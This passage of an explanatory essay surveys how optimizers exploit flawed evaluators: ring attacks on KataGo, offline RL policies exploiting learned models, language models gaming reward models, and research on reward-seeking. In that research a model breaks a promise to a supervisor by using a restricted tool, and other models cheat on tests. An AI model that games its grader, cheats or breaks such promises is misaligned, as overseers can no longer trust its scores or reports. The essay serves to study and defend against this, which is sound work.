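In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer versions, using about half as much computation as before, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

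Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*.

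| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
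| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries use rings. Against the December 2023 version, Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but deeper search defeats it more easily than the ring attacks. KataGo's developer attributes this to the mistake being only two or three moves long.

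The defenses increased the computation needed for an attack, but not enough to make attacks impractical. The separate attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat, and the last attacker from the nine rounds used 26%. Yet each round produced a version of KataGo that nearly always beat the previous attacker, as long as KataGo searched a little. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. The logarithmic rule has the same limitation because it also assumes that the options were fixed in advance.

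The developer also explains why fixing one attack leaves others. Rings can differ in size, enclosed space, the condition of the stones inside and many other respects, so the number of combinations is enormous. Once an adversary finds one or two that work, it has no reason to look for the rest.

KataGo's strength in ordinary play is separate from its vulnerability to these attacks. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin had an advantage of two extra stones. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), published after the second game, described Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. By contrast, the expert on Wang's team beat an older version of KataGo after giving it nine extra stones.

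### Policies that exploit a learned model

A system can also exploit errors in its own evaluator when it has no opponent. In one kind of offline reinforcement learning, the system trains a model on recorded data to predict the results of each action, then trains a policy on experience simulated by that model. The policy may learn to enter situations where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. Designers therefore subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model seems uncertain, often based on how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

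Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such penalties track the model's errors on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first tested each model on data from policies other than the one that produced its training data. Then they trained new policies inside the model without a penalty, chose the five whose rewards the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the error, where 1 means the two put every case in the same order.

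| Penalty | HalfCheetah, recorded data | HalfCheetah, exploited | Hopper, recorded data | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement between two models | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise estimate from any model | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The three better penalties track error less well on exploited data for HalfCheetah but about equally well for Hopper. Exploitation therefore doesn't always make error bars useless, and a designer can't tell from recorded data alone whether it will.

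The logarithmic rule needs stronger evidence than even a high rank correlation. A penalty that is always a tenth of the error has a perfect rank correlation with it but leaves most of the overestimate in place. Lu and colleagues also trained the policies in this test without a penalty, so training did not push them to avoid it. A policy trained on penalized rewards would gain most from situations where the error is large and the penalty small, so the correlation could be weaker in its exploited data.

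### Language models that learn what their grader rewards

The same kind of exploitation occurs when language models train on a reward model's scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The language model learned to exploit this and kept apologizing until its training collapsed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies reward models that score each step of a solution. Language models trained on these scores came to score almost perfectly while their true accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from changes in style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes such failures to two problems. The reward model represents what people want imperfectly, and training changes the answers it scores.

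A language model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards. It could then write an overrated answer on the first attempt, even for a grader it had never encountered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

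Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes. They train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which state that the grader rewards one behavior while the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences. The difference in behavior between the copies shows which preference the model follows.

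They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish a programming task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
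|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Tests with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, showed a similar trend on average, though its strength varied by task. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. These results cover particular tasks and versions that OpenAI had not trained for safety, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

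Related evidence comes from other models. In a 2025 experiment that Højmark and colleagues build on, Marks and colleagues taught a language model what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model then acted on those preferences. Højmark and colleagues also review reports from 2026. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward. The evaluator METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

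### Turner's argument against optimizing a grader

In a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against designs in which an actor proposes plans solely to get a high evaluation from a grader. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. A plan can get a high estimate either by producing diamonds or by fooling the grader. If the actor can choose among long and varied plans, some of them will probably fool the grader into giving a higher estimate than any honest plan would get. A sufficiently capable actor will find these plans because it is searching for high estimates.

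Turner illustrates this with two children, one who wants to work hard and behave well, and another who wants plans that his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behavior. At first both do their homework. As the second child learns more about his mother, he finds things that raise her evaluation for bad reasons, such as spending time near a gym teacher she likes. The first child has no use for these discoveries because they don't help him work hard.

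Turner doubts that a better grader would solve the problem, since the actor can study how it works. Correcting for the optimizer's curse doesn't solve it either, because a wide search will also find mistakes in the prior or error bars that the correction relies on. The argument doesn't apply to every use of evaluations. Turner expects little harm when a person compares three research projects, for example, and also allows using a grader during training, as long as the trained system does not end up pursuing the grader's output.

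KataGo's record supports the claim that steered search can find large errors in a very capable evaluator, and that patching them one at a time is difficult. It doesn't show that every evaluator has such errors. A formal proof checker can be exact, and then optimizing for its acceptance produces valid proofs. Turner's argument is strongest where the grader must predict the consequences of plans in the real world, because no exact check exists there. Højmark and colleagues give evidence that ordinary training can move a model toward pursuing the grader's approval, even if nobody designed it to.

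### Making evaluators harder to exploit

A designer can replace the error bar with a worst case. The system keeps a set of evaluators that might be right, called an ambiguity set, and ranks each option by the lowest value any of them gives it. Dearnaley suggests that infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of decisions under Knightian uncertainty, is a formal version of this idea. If the correct evaluator is in the set, an option's true value is never below its worst-case value. This guarantee holds for both steered and random search and does not depend on N.

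In the earlier example with d = 1,000, if the designer knows only the size of the weights in the error, the set has to include every direction, and the largest possible error for an option is s times its length. Random and aimed options of the same length both lose about 32 widths, so the penalty doesn't help the system choose between them. If the designer also knows that the error depends on only ten particular numbers out of the thousand, the largest possible error is s times the length of that ten-number part. A typical random option then loses about 3 widths, while an option aimed along the error still loses 32. The caution penalty of Yu and colleagues works in much the same way. This approach needs a set large enough to contain the truth but small enough to leave good options with useful values. For KataGo, the set would have had to include an evaluator that judged rings correctly, before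 anyone knew that rings mattered.

Adversarial training instead tries to remove the evaluator's errors by finding options that fool it and training it on them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies this to reward models. Language models trained with the adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the reference policy per token, and a language-model judge preferred their answers to those of models trained with the ordinary reward model. This is encouraging, although the judge could share some of the reward models' mistakes.

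However, *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defenses, notes that a defense against one kind of attack usually gives little protection against other kinds. Adversarial training therefore needs either attacks as varied as those the evaluator will face, or an evaluator that generalizes from a few of them. Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to train the attackers in their nine rounds as to train the defender. They suggest looking for attacks that take less computation to generate, training against a population of strategies, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning.

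Dearnaley and Turner both suggest a more fundamental solution, an agent that wants the true value itself. Such an agent has a reason to avoid its own errors, which an agent that wants only the score lacks. If a strange plan receives an enormous score, the agent that wants the true value can treat the score as a sign of a mistake and look for a safe way to check it.

This solution needs a way to give an agent the right goal and to confirm that training has done so. Good behavior under grading can't confirm it, because a reward-seeking model can behave just as well. The agent must also be able to notice where its knowledge is unreliable. KataGo was trained to win games, so it gained nothing from wrongly expecting to win, but it still failed to recognize the danger of rings because it had seen too few of them. This rarely mattered in ordinary games, because no opponent was steering toward rings.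 An agent with the right goal might similarly do well with imperfect estimates, as long as neither an opponent nor its own planning searches for the places where those estimates are too high.
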